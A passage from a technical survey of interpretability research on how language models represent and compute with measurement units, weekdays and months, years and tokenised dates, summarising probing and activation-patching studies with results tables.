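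Sasaki and colleagues therefore repeated the test with small neural networks, which can learn an abrupt switch. For close pairs, R² rose to 0.36 for networks using lengths on a common scale, compared with 0.74 for networks using the number and unit differences. The cue account still fits better, but by a factor of two rather than 20. Qwen3-4B-Base treats pairs with the same lengths differently depending on how the lengths are written, so it does not compare only converted lengths.

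The signs work about as well for close pairs of imperial lengths (R² of 0.71) and metric masses (0.72), and slightly less well when metric and imperial masses are mixed (0.64). They fail for mixed lengths, where the R² of −0.06 is worse than always predicting the average. One likely reason is that some of these units, such as the metre and the yard, are almost the same size, so knowing which is larger helps little. A formula that also used the rough size of each difference reached 0.30.

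The model's preference does not seem to come from how the numbers look. Formulas that combined the units with either the first digit or the number of digits reached at most 0.19 for close pairs of metric lengths.

### Swapping the number and unit differences

Sasaki and colleagues then used distributed alignment search to look for one part of the model's activations that holds the difference between the numbers and another that holds the difference between the units. They replaced the two parts with activations from two other questions.

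Suppose the number difference is 2.18, from "300 m or 2 cm", and the unit difference is −3, from "900 mm or 2 m". They add up to −0.82, so the model should now choose the second quantity in its own prompt. At the last token of the second unit, Qwen3-4B-Base gave the predicted answer in 88 to 94% of cases, depending on the layer, compared with 50% for guessing.

The same kind of swap also worked fairly well for the two lengths on a common scale. On identical pairs of questions, it succeeded on average 89% of the time for the number and unit differences and 81% of the time for the common-scale lengths. Neither using random directions nor exchanging the two parts with each other did better than chance.

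These experiments show that the number and unit differences affect the answer, but not that the model combines them only approximately. The predicted answers came from adding the two differences exactly, which is the correct rule. Given the 81% figure, the model may also hold converted lengths. Sasaki and colleagues accept that exact computation is possible and may exist alongside the cues. They did not identify the attention heads or neurons that make the comparison, whereas Nikankin and colleagues traced the arithmetic rules they found to individual neurons.

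Models that reason in writing may work differently. When asked to compare 4.597 cm with 46.431 mm, Qwen3-4B-Thinking wrote that 4.597 cm is 45.97 mm and correctly chose 46.431 mm. For 53.358 cm and 0.047 mm, it also did the conversion but added that 0.047 mm is only a tiny fraction of a millimetre. The researchers read examples of this text but did not study the activations behind it. A written conversion spreads the comparison over many tokens, so the experiments above would need changes to apply to such models.

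### Embedding models and unit conversion

Embedding models produce one vector for a whole text. They usually learn through contrastive training, which moves the vectors of similar texts together and those of dissimilar texts apart. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (Opitz and Michail, 2026) tested whether 24 of these models place the vectors of equal measurements close together.

Equal quantities such as 1 metre and 100 centimetres should ideally have vectors with a similarity close to 1. In one study, none of the conversions tested came close to that over the whole range of values. The best result in the study's two main examples was about 0.9, for seconds and milliseconds in Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B. In the older all-mpnet-base-v2, similarity dropped sharply as the quantities grew. A score of 0.9 is hard to interpret alone, because two unequal durations might score almost as high.

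A second test avoids this problem by ranking similarities. For example, 2 metres should be more similar to 2.5 metres than to 7 metres. The models ranked 68% of such pairs correctly on average, and the best model ranked 75% correctly, compared with 50% by chance. Larger models were not clearly better. The test kept the unit the same, so the errors come from how the models represent numbers, not from unit conversion.

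Some errors suggest that the models respond to how a number is written. In both main examples, 2.5 metres came out as more similar to 7.5 metres than to 3 metres. When Opitz and Michail tested numbers without units, similarity followed shared characters or tokens more closely than numerical distance in 19 of the 24 models. Marjieh and colleagues found that both written form and numerical distance affected similarity in models that generate text, but numerical distance usually mattered more.

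The similarity score weights every dimension of the vectors equally, so it might miss information that the vectors contain. The researchers fitted linear probes to give useful dimensions more weight, but accuracy on new pairs rose only from 67% to 68%. They suspect that contrastive training does little to reward arranging texts by physical size.

These results do not carry over directly to models that generate text. An embedding model processes each measurement separately, so its vector has to contain everything needed for any later comparison. A generating model has both measurements in one prompt, and its attention heads can combine them. The Qwen3 models that Sasaki and colleagues tested, for example, come from the same family as Qwen3-Embedding-4B, and they compare lengths well unless the lengths are close.

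### Early tests of measurements

Before large generative models became common, researchers tested how models such as BERT and RoBERTa, which fill in missing words, handle measurements. In *Masked Measurement Prediction*, Spokoyny, Jin and colleagues (2021) hid the number and unit in Wikipedia sentences and tried to predict both from the rest of the sentence. They trained simple output layers on RoBERTa's activations and compared the results with and without training RoBERTa itself.

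With RoBERTa left unchanged, the output layers often identified the physical dimension, such as length or time, scoring 67.5 out of 100. A simple baseline scored 33.1, and full training raised the score to about 87. The unit was harder to identify, with scores of 29.8 without full training and 54.9 with it. Predicted numbers were typically off by a factor of 23 without full training and 3.3 with it. RoBERTa's activations therefore contained information about the kind of quantity that belonged in a sentence, but much less about its size.

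In *Do Language Models Understand Measurements?*, Park, Ryu and Choi (2022) tested unit conversion by asking models to complete sentences such as "3.5g and 3500mg are [blank] value" with "same" or "different". They trained only the output layer for this task. BERT was right 62% of the time. BioBERT, which had learned from biomedical articles, reached 73%, so training on text with many measurements may help.

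Park and colleagues then added information about each digit's place in its number, which raised BERT's accuracy to 88% and BioBERT's to 90%. This suggests that some errors came from how the models processed the numbers, not from a lack of information about the units.

Converting every measurement to a standard unit before giving it to BioBERT raised the model's accuracy at comparing quantities from 90% to 95%. But its accuracy at judging whether a medical value such as 85 mg/dL of glucose was normal fell from 87% to 78%. The model's knowledge of normal values seems to depend on the units people usually write them in.

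### Facts in unfamiliar units

Larger models show a similar dependence. *On Generalization across Measurement Systems* (Bui, Park and colleagues, 2025) asked seven open models for incomes per person, food prices and distances between cities in many units. When free to choose the unit, the models gave incomes in US dollars 80% of the time. They gave food prices per kilogram or per pound, whichever was normal in the country concerned.

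Accuracy usually fell when the question required another unit. The researchers scored answers from 0 to 100, where 100 means no error. For food prices in countries that use kilograms, Llama 3.3 70B scored 57 per kilogram but only 29 per pound. Its score for distances fell by only 4 points when it had to answer in miles instead of kilometres. Even when the question was in Korean, the model scored 38 points lower for incomes in Korean won than for incomes in dollars.

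One explanation is that these models recall a fact in its usual unit and then convert it. The largest models could do this in separate steps, and written reasoning removed nearly all of their disadvantage with other currencies. But the longer answers cost more, up to 300% more for an income in Eritrean nakfa. Bui and colleagues did not examine the models' internals. To test the explanation, researchers could check whether a model's activations contain the amount in dollars just before it answers in won, and whether changing that amount changes the answer.

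### Formulas, physical dimensions and doses

Units also cause errors when a model has all the information it needs. In *How Reliable Are Large Language Models for Soil Organic Carbon Assessment?*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) gave seven recent commercial models a formula for the carbon stored in a layer of soil:

stock = concentration × density × thickness × (1 − share of stones) × 0.1.

A stone-free soil layer 10 cm thick, with 20 grams of carbon per kilogram and a density of 1.3 grams per cubic centimetre, holds 26 tonnes of carbon per hectare. If the thickness were given as 100 mm, a model that put 100 into the formula without converting it to centimetres would get 260.

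The models answered with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. When all units matched the formula and there were no stones, six of the seven were right in 93 to 100% of cases. Changing the unit of one input or of the answer, without changing the amount of carbon, lowered the accuracy of these six by 22 to 45 percentage points on average. Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy fell from over 99% to 60% in cases without stones and 49% in cases with them. The seventh, Mistral Medium 3.5, lost only 2 points on average but was often wrong with the original units too.

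A unit change can cause errors because the model misses the new unit, uses the wrong conversion factor, or gets the extra multiplication wrong. Cheng and colleagues scored only the final numbers, so their results do not separate these causes. Tests inside open models could separate them, for example by checking whether the activations contain the converted thickness before the model calculates the stock.

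A more basic skill is knowing which physical dimensions a quantity has. Speed is length divided by time, so its exponents are 1 for length and −1 for time. *AI Buckingham* (2026) tested this skill in three small OpenAI models as part of a system that searches for physical laws. GPT-4o mini often gave wrong exponents, GPT-4.1 mini mainly failed on derived and electromagnetic quantities, and GPT-5 mini made only isolated errors. Letting the models revise their work after a check against reference material raised the success rate by 52.5 percentage points for GPT-4o mini, 15 for GPT-4.1 mini and 2 for GPT-5 mini.

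In *CMPhysBench* (2025), a test of advanced physics, each of the 17 models tested made roughly 300 to 460 errors, of which at most six involved units or dimensions. Most of the others involved the wrong concept or faulty mathematics. No study of models' internals has yet shown whether they represent a dimension such as length separately from units such as the metre.

A unit error can make a medical calculation wrong by a large factor. *From Scores to Steps* (2025), which classifies errors in such calculations, gives the example of a creatinine level of 134 µmol/L in a formula that expects mg/dL. The correct input is about 1.5 mg/dL, so a model that enters 134 uses a value almost 90 times too high.

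*Protocol-constrained AI enhances tacrolimus dosing accuracy in kidney transplant care* reports that the first version of its system gave the wrong final dose of a transplant drug in 20.8% of cases, and in 14.9% after the researchers improved the prompt. The calculation errors also included mistakes with percentages and rounding, so these figures don't measure how often the model mishandled a unit.

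## Do models calculate with weekdays and months as circles?

Language models arrange weekdays and months in circles, with Sunday next to Monday and December next to January. However, Llama-3.1-8B works out "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers, rather than by moving halfway round the circle of months. Later layers then turn 14 into February. This is the only model in which researchers have traced the calculation in detail. For weekdays, positions between two neighbours on the circle also seem to have no meaning of their own.

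### Circles in three models

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find such circles. They grouped dictionary directions that point roughly the same way and plotted the activations reconstructed from each group. In GPT-2 small, they found circles for weekdays, months and the years of the 20th century. In Mistral 7B, they found circles for weekdays and months, but no other clear examples among the roughly 2,000 groups they inspected.

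They then gave models questions such as "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is" and "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from January is". The questions covered every starting day or month and every step up to a full week or year.

| Model | Weekdays correct | Months correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

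Guessing would get about 7 weekdays and 12 months right, so GPT-2 has the circles but cannot do the task.

For the other two models, Engels and colleagues fitted a circular probe to the activations at the starting day or month. They moved the activation's point on the circle, say from Monday to Thursday, and set the rest of the activation to its average over all questions. In early layers, this changed the answers' scores almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a question about Thursday. In Mistral, they also tried points inside and outside the circle, and the answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

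Later layers can therefore read the starting point from the circle, and a natural guess is that they then rotate it. Months are 30° apart, so if December is at 0°, August is at 240°. Adding six months adds 180°, which gives 420°, the same position as 60°, or February. Rotation needs no special rule for the turn of the year. Small networks trained on modular addition do add by angles. Engels and colleagues also found a clear circle for the answer at Mistral's last token, in layer 25, after subtracting what the starting day and the step could each explain. They suggested that the model might use the Clock or the Pizza method.

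But their interventions changed only the starting point. The answer would change in the same way if the model used the circle to look up the month's number and then did ordinary arithmetic. Mistral's mistakes are also inconclusive. Of its 18 wrong weekdays, 13 were one day too early, and of its 19 wrong months, 17 were one month too early. Either a rotation that stops slightly short or counting the starting day as day one would produce such errors.

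### Six months after August

Feucht and colleagues tested this guess in Llama-3.1-8B. They asked the model about months, weekdays and hours on a 24-hour clock, with steps of up to two full cycles, and compared these questions with plain sums.

The model did much worse when a calculation passed the end of a cycle, which the researchers placed after December, Sunday and 23:00. If it were calculating by rotation, "three months after November" should be no harder than "three months after June", because a rotation has no start or end.

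| Task | Correct without passing the end | Correct after passing the end |
|---|---|---|
| Months | 100% | 55% |
| Weekdays | 95% | 65% |
| Hours | 100% | 61% |

The comparison is not entirely fair, because questions that go past the end of the cycle also have larger steps on average. The difficulty may also depend on the wording. With the prompts of Engels and colleagues, the closely related Llama 3 8B answered 143 of 144 month questions correctly, although they compared only the model's scores for the twelve months. Evidence from inside the model is better than these test results.

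Using distributed alignment search, Feucht and colleagues looked for the starting point, the step and the answer at the last token. Just before the MLP in layer 18, they could swap the starting point or the step between calendar questions with 93 to 99% success. Just after it, success for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and swaps of the answer now worked 85% of the time for months and 98% for weekdays. This MLP therefore does much of the combining of the inputs, as it does in plain addition.

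Circular probes detected the circle of months at the starting month's token throughout the layers. At the last token, they did not reliably detect a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25. If the model rotated the circle of months to get the answer, the answer's circle should already be there in layer 18. This is only moderate evidence against rotation, because the probes covered only the five strongest components of the activations and could have missed a weaker circle. In Mistral, Engels and colleagues could see the answer's circle only after subtracting other information.

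**Swaps between sums and calendar questions.** In an experiment that doesn't depend on finding a circle, Feucht and colleagues took the part of the activation that holds the answer to "6 + 8 =" and patched it into a question about months. The model tended to answer February. Such swaps succeeded about as often as the model normally answers months questions correctly, and at least 40% of the time in each of the three calendar tasks.

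The reverse swap shows the number that the model uses to reach a calendar answer. When the researchers patched from "six months after August" into a plain sum, the model answered 14 (8 + 6), or sometimes 114. They suggest that the hundreds digit is unreliable because calendar questions never need it. Counting both kinds of answer, the swap worked in more than 60% of cases, and it never made the name of a month more likely.

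The most informative cases are questions with the same answer but different sums. "Two months after January" and "fourteen months after January" both lead to March, so on a circle of months they would end at the same point. After the swap, however, the first gives 3 and the second gives 15. At layer 18, the model represents the full sum and has not yet reduced it to one of twelve months.

Feucht and colleagues also trained circular probes on plain sums and used them to steer calendar questions. "Four months after March" corresponds to 4 + 3 = 7, so moving the relevant circles to the positions for 6 should change the answer from July to June. On average, the intended answers became likely, but the results varied a lot between questions. Steering worked for most targets with "seven months after January" and largely failed with "three months after January".

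Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account of the work, calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" because the researchers had to enlarge the circles tenfold. The swaps are better evidence because they use activations the model itself produced.

### The shared neurons

The 28 neurons that do most of the addition in layer 18 also serve the calendar tasks. Feucht and colleagues selected them because they write strongly into the part of the activation that holds the answer to a sum. When they applied the same criterion to the other tasks, they found 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours. All but one of these were among the 28.

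The neurons fall into groups by period, as in plain addition. A neuron with period 10 that responds to "seven hours after 06:00" also responds to "seventeen hours after 16:00" and "seven months after June". The model makes little use of the neurons with the longest periods in calendar tasks, probably because the sums in these tasks are small.

The researchers switched off either these 28 neurons or all the others in the layer's MLP. The calendar rows below cover steps of up to one cycle.

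| Task | Normal accuracy | Only the 28 left on | The 28 switched off | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% | 14% |
| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% | 4% |
| Addition | 95% | 86% | 24% | 0.5% |

The 28 neurons make up 0.2% of that MLP, yet they are nearly enough on their own to produce its contribution. The model still performs well above chance without them, so they are not the whole mechanism.

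Two of the neurons have period 2, one for even sums and one for odd sums. When the researchers switched off only these two, the model gave more probability to the neighbours of the right answer, which would be January and March if the right answer were February. This supports the idea that short periods help the model distinguish neighbouring numbers.

Weekdays fit the account least well. When Feucht and colleagues patched from weekday questions into sums, the model's answers were 4 higher than expected, as if Monday were 5 instead of 1. But steering worked best with Saturday as 0. The researchers have no good explanation for either result. The two numberings partly agree if the model ignores the tens digit, because 10 to 16 in the first and 0 to 6 in the second both run from Saturday to Friday. However, 5 would still mean Monday in the first and Thursday in the second.

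### Right sums, wrong months

When Llama gets a month question wrong, it has often added correctly but failed to turn the sum into a month. For example, it fails on "Twenty months after October". October is month 10, so the sum is 30 and the answer is June. When the researchers patched activations from month questions the model had answered incorrectly into plain addition prompts, the model gave the correct sum in 63% of cases.

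Accuracy on months falls from 100% for sums up to 12 to 68% for sums from 13 to 24 and 31% for larger sums. Feucht and colleagues did not study how the model gets from 14 to February. It might subtract 12, or have learned separate links from 13 to January, 14 to February and so on. Separate links would explain why the model does worse on large sums, since 30 rarely stands for June in text. The model also does badly when asked directly for a remainder after division by 7, 12 or 24, so it doesn't seem to have a reliable general method for this step.

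The study covers one model and only questions that count forwards. The model might use a different method for questions like "four months before July" or "how many months from July to September".

### Smooth movement or seven steps?

Researchers draw the circle of weekdays as a curve through seven points. Two studies of Llama-3.1-8B seem to reach opposite conclusions about whether the parts of the curve between the points mean anything, which is a separate question from how the model adds.

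In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) used questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?". For each correct answer, they averaged the activations at the last token in layer 28, and they fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. Then they moved the activation from one day to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line.

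When the researchers steered the model along the curve from Monday to Thursday, for example, the probability moved to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that are not neighbours. The researchers also scored how far the outputs strayed from those the model produces without steering, with lower scores being more natural. For weekdays, the curve scored 0.34 and the line 0.93. For months, the scores were 0.36 and 1.09.

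They also worked backwards, searching for activations that would produce a smooth sequence of outputs. These followed the fitted curve much better than a straight line did, with an R² of 0.77 compared with 0.42 for weekdays. The steering comparison is somewhat biased towards the curve, though, because the researchers changed only the 64 main components of the activation when steering along the curve but replaced all of it when steering along the line. This difference may account for some of the unnatural outputs.

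Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, fitted the curve in a similar way but intervened much earlier. In sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", they moved the activation at the weekday's own token in layer 2 and measured the effect at the end of the sentence. Equal steps hardly changed the output near each weekday but changed it much more between weekdays. This difference grew from layer to layer.

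They also measured how strongly a tiny change in layer 2 affects layer 28. In Llama, a change along the ring had 3.7 times as large an effect between weekdays as at the weekdays themselves. The ratio was 6.7 in Mistral 7B and 1.3 in GPT-2 XL. For all directions together, the ratio in Llama was only 1.12. The areas of low sensitivity stretch inwards and outwards from each weekday like the spokes of a wheel.

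Earlier work had found that models react less to small changes around natural activations than around artificial ones. This would suggest that the weekdays are seven separate states and that the activations between them are artificial. Gupta and colleagues caution that researchers do not yet know how reliably low sensitivity identifies natural activations. Part of the pattern also comes from the scores of the weekday names, because the effect shrank when the researchers excluded those names from the output, although its seven peaks remained.

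The two studies differ in several ways that affect the result.

| | Wurgaft and colleagues | Gupta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Weekday arithmetic | Mainly ordinary sentences |
| Token changed | The last one, which holds the answer | The weekday in the text |
| Layer changed | 28 of 32 | 2 of 32 |
| Result of equal steps | Gradual change | Sudden changes between weekdays |

The choice of layer matters because later layers can alter the activation. After layer 28, only a few layers remain before the model scores the possible next tokens. An activation halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday gives both names similar scores, and moving it towards one day gradually raises that day's score relative to the other's. This would happen even if the halfway point had no meaning of its own. A change in layer 2 passes through many more layers, which can pull an in-between activation towards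 one of the two days. Wurgaft and colleagues chose a late layer to make sure that the model had finished forming the geometry.

The prompt could matter because an arithmetic question pushes the model to name a weekday. The seven weekday names together get 74% of the next-token probability after such a question, compared with 2% at the end of the ordinary sentences. Gupta and colleagues therefore repeated their test on the arithmetic questions. Steering the weekday's token in layer 2 again produced steps, and steering the answer's token in layer 28 again produced a smooth change, so the prompt is not the main reason for the disagreement.

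The effects of layer and token are hard to separate on these questions. Steering the weekday's token stops working by layer 22, and steering the answer's token has no effect before layer 18, where Feucht and colleagues found that the model combines its inputs.

### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

If the points between weekdays on the circle have a meaning, some text should produce activations there. Engels and colleagues thought they had found such text. In layer 30 of Mistral 7B, "very early" moved a weekday's activation towards the previous day, and "very late" moved it towards the next. They took this as evidence that the circle represents time continuously.

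Gupta and colleagues tested whether the time of day shifts a weekday's position on the ring in Llama-3.1-8B, using sentences that gave a clock time and a weekday. Early times moved the weekday towards the day before and late times towards the day after, but by at most 6.3°. Neighbouring weekdays were 44° to 60° apart. If the ring represented time evenly, the end of a day would be about 25° from noon, four times the largest shift they saw. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

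About 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the weekday circle, so the model represents clock time mainly in other directions. To find out which directions the model uses, the researchers took prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and steered the weekday's activation. Moving it halfway to the next or previous day along the circle changed the predicted hour by about a minute at most. A change of the same size in the early-to-late direction, with the part along the circle removed, moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later.

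Positions between weekdays might instead represent uncertainty about which day is meant. Gupta and colleagues varied how strongly a sentence favoured one of two days, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", and examined the activation at the full stop. As the sentence became less certain, the activation moved towards the centre of the circle along the line from one day's position. When the sentence favoured neither day, the activation was 21 to 27% closer to the centre than when the sentence left no doubt about the day. It did not move into the gap between the two days, although the lines for neighbouring days were too close together to separate cleanly.

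Lastly, the researchers looked at 32,799 web excerpts that ended in a weekday. Activations for the same weekday were so widely scattered that they seemed to fill the gaps between weekdays. To see whether the weekday or the preceding text caused the scatter, the researchers replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six weekdays. The preceding text mostly shifted all seven versions together. Subtracting this shared shift reduced the scatter from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius and left seven clusters with little between them.

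This test included only the names of weekdays, so it cannot rule out every meaning for the gaps. In Mistral 7B, Engels and colleagues had also found that "weekend" lies between Saturday and Sunday, and that "winter" lies between December and January. These positions make sense, but they belong to separate words with their own meanings, so they do not show that the model can use every point in between.

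### What a circle shows about the calculation

A circular layout shows that a model represents neighbouring days or months as similar, including the last and the first. Patterns in the training text can produce this layout without any arithmetic, and GPT-2 has the layout but cannot use it for arithmetic.

Interventions can show that a model uses the information in a circle, but not how it uses it. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circle of months is present at the starting month and again when the answer is nearly ready. In between, the model adds using number circles, whose periods suit decimal numbers rather than weeks or years. So the model may well calculate geometrically, but not with the circles of weekdays or months.

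This also makes the answer's circle in Mistral ambiguous. Engels and colleagues saw it as a hint of rotation, but a model that first adds and then converts the sum would also produce a circle. The swap between sums and calendar questions could show which method Mistral uses. If it rotates, "two months after January" and "fourteen months after January" should leave it in the same state, whereas if it adds as Llama does, they should give the sums 3 and 15.

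The empty gaps are weak evidence about this choice, because a model that only moves by whole days could rotate between seven separate positions. But they show that a smooth curve through a model's activations may include points that the model never uses. Weekdays may be an extreme case because there are only seven, and Gupta and colleagues leave continuous quantities to later work.

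## How are years and full dates represented?

Language models encode years in order, and their representations of the names of people, songs and news events also contain information about dates. The tokeniser may split a written date such as 10271606 (27 October 1606) at points that don't match the boundaries between month, day and year, so the model has to put the parts back together. Researchers have measured how often models succeed, but they know little about how models apply month lengths, leap years or the rules of other calendars.

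### Dates behind names

In an early study, *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tested whether a model's activations at a name contain a date that the prompt does not mention. They ran names and headlines through Llama 2 and Pythia models and trained linear probes on the activation at the last token. The table gives R² on examples left out of training.

| Dataset | Examples | Period | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B |
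|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical figures, by year of death | 37,539 | 1000 BC to AD 2000 | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books, by release date | 31,321 | 1950 to 2020 | 0.788 | 0.885 |
| *New York Times* headlines, by publication date | 28,389 | 2010 to 2020 | 0.564 | 0.746 |

The estimates improved through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Using small neural networks as probes hardly improved the estimates and sometimes made them worse. Asking for the date in the prompt made little difference, so the models seem to retrieve the date whenever the name appears.

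An accurate probe does not prove that the model has a timeline, because the order may come from the probe's training. If a model had only a separate, unordered direction for each century, a probe could still learn to map the 18th-century direction to 1750 and the 19th-century direction to 1850, and its estimates would look like a timeline.

Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving a whole century of historical figures, a decade of works or a year of headlines out of training. A probe that had learned only one value per century would have none for the missing century. They measured each estimate's error as the share of other examples that the probe placed closer to the correct date, so random guessing gives 0.5. In Llama 2 70B, leaving out a block raised the error only from 0.115 to 0.119 for historical figures, from 0.105 to 0.122 for works and from 0.182 to 0.200 for headlines. In the same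 test on places, leaving out a country more than doubled the error.

The result counts against the simplest version of the objection. But a missing century usually has neighbours on both sides, and features that overlap its boundaries could still place it correctly. Gurnee and Tegmark accept that a hierarchy of such features remains possible. The probes' error also rose from 0.159 to 0.271 when they were tested on a type of work left out of their training, such as books. They still ordered these works fairly well, so the error came mostly from misplacing the starting point of the scale.

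*World Properties without World Models* (2026) later challenged this using the same historical figures. Static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector, predicted the year of death with an R² of 0.42 to 0.57. Word associations alone reveal much about when someone lived, since a name like Blanche of Castile sounds medieval and one like Carl Sagan sounds modern. Llama 2 improves on these predictions, but mostly by sorting names into rough groups more accurately. Still, *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) could put texts in rough chronological order using embeddings and a few examples marked as early or late, so the order is not purely a product of training probes.

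Gurnee and Tegmark also found individual neurons whose activity tracks time. The activity of one neuron in layer 19 of Llama 2 7B correlated at 0.77 with the release dates of works. Setting this neuron to different values changed the decade the model predicted when completing statements that a song, film or book "was written in 19". But when the researchers switched it off, eight of the ten largest increases in the model's prediction error came at words or punctuation, mostly in titles, and only two came in years. The neuron may therefore help the model recall works from a period as well as date them.

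### Distance from the present

The probes above tested for evenly spaced calendar years, but when models compare years directly, their answers suggest uneven spacing. *The Other Mind* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) used the similarity task that Marjieh and colleagues had used for numbers. Twelve models rated the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524, then rated the same pairs with the word "number" instead of "year".

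The researchers compared the ratings with a distance measured from 2025:

d(i, j) = | log |i − 2025| − log |j − 2025| |.

If the two years are on opposite sides of 2025, the formula adds the logarithms instead of subtracting them. With natural logarithms, 2005 and 2015 are 0.69 apart, while 1525 and 1625 are only 0.22 apart, so a decade near the present produces a larger distance than a century in the distant past. The formula applies the compression described by Weber's law to distance from the present.

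The table shows how much of the variation in the year ratings each measure explained, as R², in the five largest or best-known models.

| Model | Logarithm of the year | Edit distance | Distance from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.54 |

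Distance from 2025 fitted best in six of the twelve models, often by a small margin. In GPT-4o, it also fitted slightly better than the plain logarithm when the prompt described the values as numbers, even though the present year should not matter in that case. Li and colleagues chose 2025 in advance rather than estimating it from the data. In a separate check, they looked for the point where models rated neighbouring years as least similar, and found a fairly clear one between 2010 and 2024 in five models. The evidence supports a reference point somewhere in the recent past in some of the larger models.

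To look for a mechanism, the researchers searched the ten open models for MLP neurons that responded much more strongly when the same digits followed "Year" than when they followed "Number". These usually made up about 1% of MLP neurons. In several models, the average activity of the 1,000 most selective neurons was lowest near recent years and rose with distance in both directions. In one layer of Qwen2.5 72B, the best-fitting one, the logarithm of the distance from 2025 explained 76% of the variation in activity for past years. The researchers did not change the neurons' activity to see whether the ratings changed. The neurons might also be responding to unfamiliar years, since recent ones are much more common in text.

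Li and colleagues describe the pattern as human-like temporal cognition. They did not give people the same task, so the comparison rests on general laws of human perception. Even if people showed similar compression, that would not show that the mechanism is similar. The researchers also used three embedding models to study the structure of years in ordinary text, and these models too clustered years in the distant past and future.

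### Using a date to recall facts

A year in a prompt can determine which fact is correct, as in "In 2004, the president of South Korea was". In *Does Time Have Its Place?*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) found one or two attention heads in each of three small chat models that help recall facts that change over time, but not facts that stay the same. Switching off these heads lowered the average probability of the right answer from 29.7% to 25.6% in Llama 2 7B and from 35.4% to 26.0% in Phi-3 mini, so most of the models' ability to recall dated facts remained. Performance on facts that do not depend on a date changed by less than one percentage point. The heads also responded to descriptions such as "the year of the Athens Olympics", so they do not depend on digits.

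In *Time Travel Engine*, An, Liu and colleagues (2026) steered four open models towards earlier periods of English and Chinese, along a curve through the average activations for each period. The models began to use older language and mention people and things from the period. Steering along the curve produced fewer anachronisms than using a fixed direction for each period in the base version of Qwen2.5 14B, but more in the Llama and Gemma models. Removing the part of the direction linked to style led to more anachronisms for the oldest period, so the models' knowledge of that period is partly tied to its language. With only four periods, the curve is weak evidence that models represent historical time continuously.

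### How tokenisers split dates

These studies mostly concern years and periods. To use a full date, a model first has to identify its parts. In *Date Fragments*, Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao (2025) compared how tokenisers split the date 10271606, written in month, day, year order.

| Tokeniser | Pieces | Fragmentation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal split | 10, 27, 1606 | 0 |
| OLMo | 10, 27, 16, 06 | 0.34 |
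| GPT-3 | 1027, 16, 06 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3 and GPT-4o | 102, 716, 06 | 0.40 |
| Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek | eight single digits | 0.55 |
| Llama 2 and Phi 3.5 | eight single digits after an extra token | 0.60 |

When a date is written without separators, Llama 3 can produce a token such as 716, which joins the last digit of the day to the first two digits of the year. Separators, such as the hyphens in 2034-10-10, prevent the year, month and day from sharing a token, although Llama 3 still splits this year into 203 and 4.

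The date fragmentation ratio measures how far a split is from the ideal:

F = 0.10 × broken parts + 0.10 × lost separators + 0.05 × extra tokens + 0.30 × θ.

Each of the first two terms is 1 if its problem occurs and 0 if it doesn't. The value of θ runs from 0, when all the pieces match the ideal ones, to 1, when none do. For Llama 3, the broken parts add 0.10 and the mismatched pieces add 0.30, for a total of 0.40.

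The ratio is a rough guide at best. Its formula gives 0.65 for eight single digits, not the 0.55 the paper reports. It also treats single digits as the worst case, although they make arithmetic easier to learn and never mix two parts of a date. Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not evaluate the ratio rigorously.

They tested models on 6,500 questions involving facts tied to a date, comparisons of dates in different formats, or date arithmetic. Across six models and four periods, accuracy on the factual questions tended to be lower where fragmentation was higher, with a correlation of −0.61. Across six date formats, the correlation was −0.42. For example, GPT-4o mini scored 71% with dates like 17/10/2016 and 61% with the same dates written as 17102016.

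Fragmentation is only one possible reason why accuracy varies by period. Llama 3 splits dates from all four periods about equally, with fragmentation ratios from 0.27 to 0.30, but Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy was 45% for dates before 2000, 50% for 2010–2025 and 43% for later dates. Models probably hold more information about recent dates, regardless of how the tokeniser splits them.

### Putting the pieces back together

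To find where models reassemble a date, Bhatia and colleagues gave four Qwen2.5 models pairs of dates in different formats. They trained a linear probe on each layer to tell whether the two dates were the same. The table shows the first layer whose probe reached 80% accuracy.

| Model | Dates from 1600–2010 | Dates from 2010–2025 | Dates from 2025–2599 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 12 | never | 12 |
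| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 15 | 16 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8 | 21 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4 | 17 | 4 |

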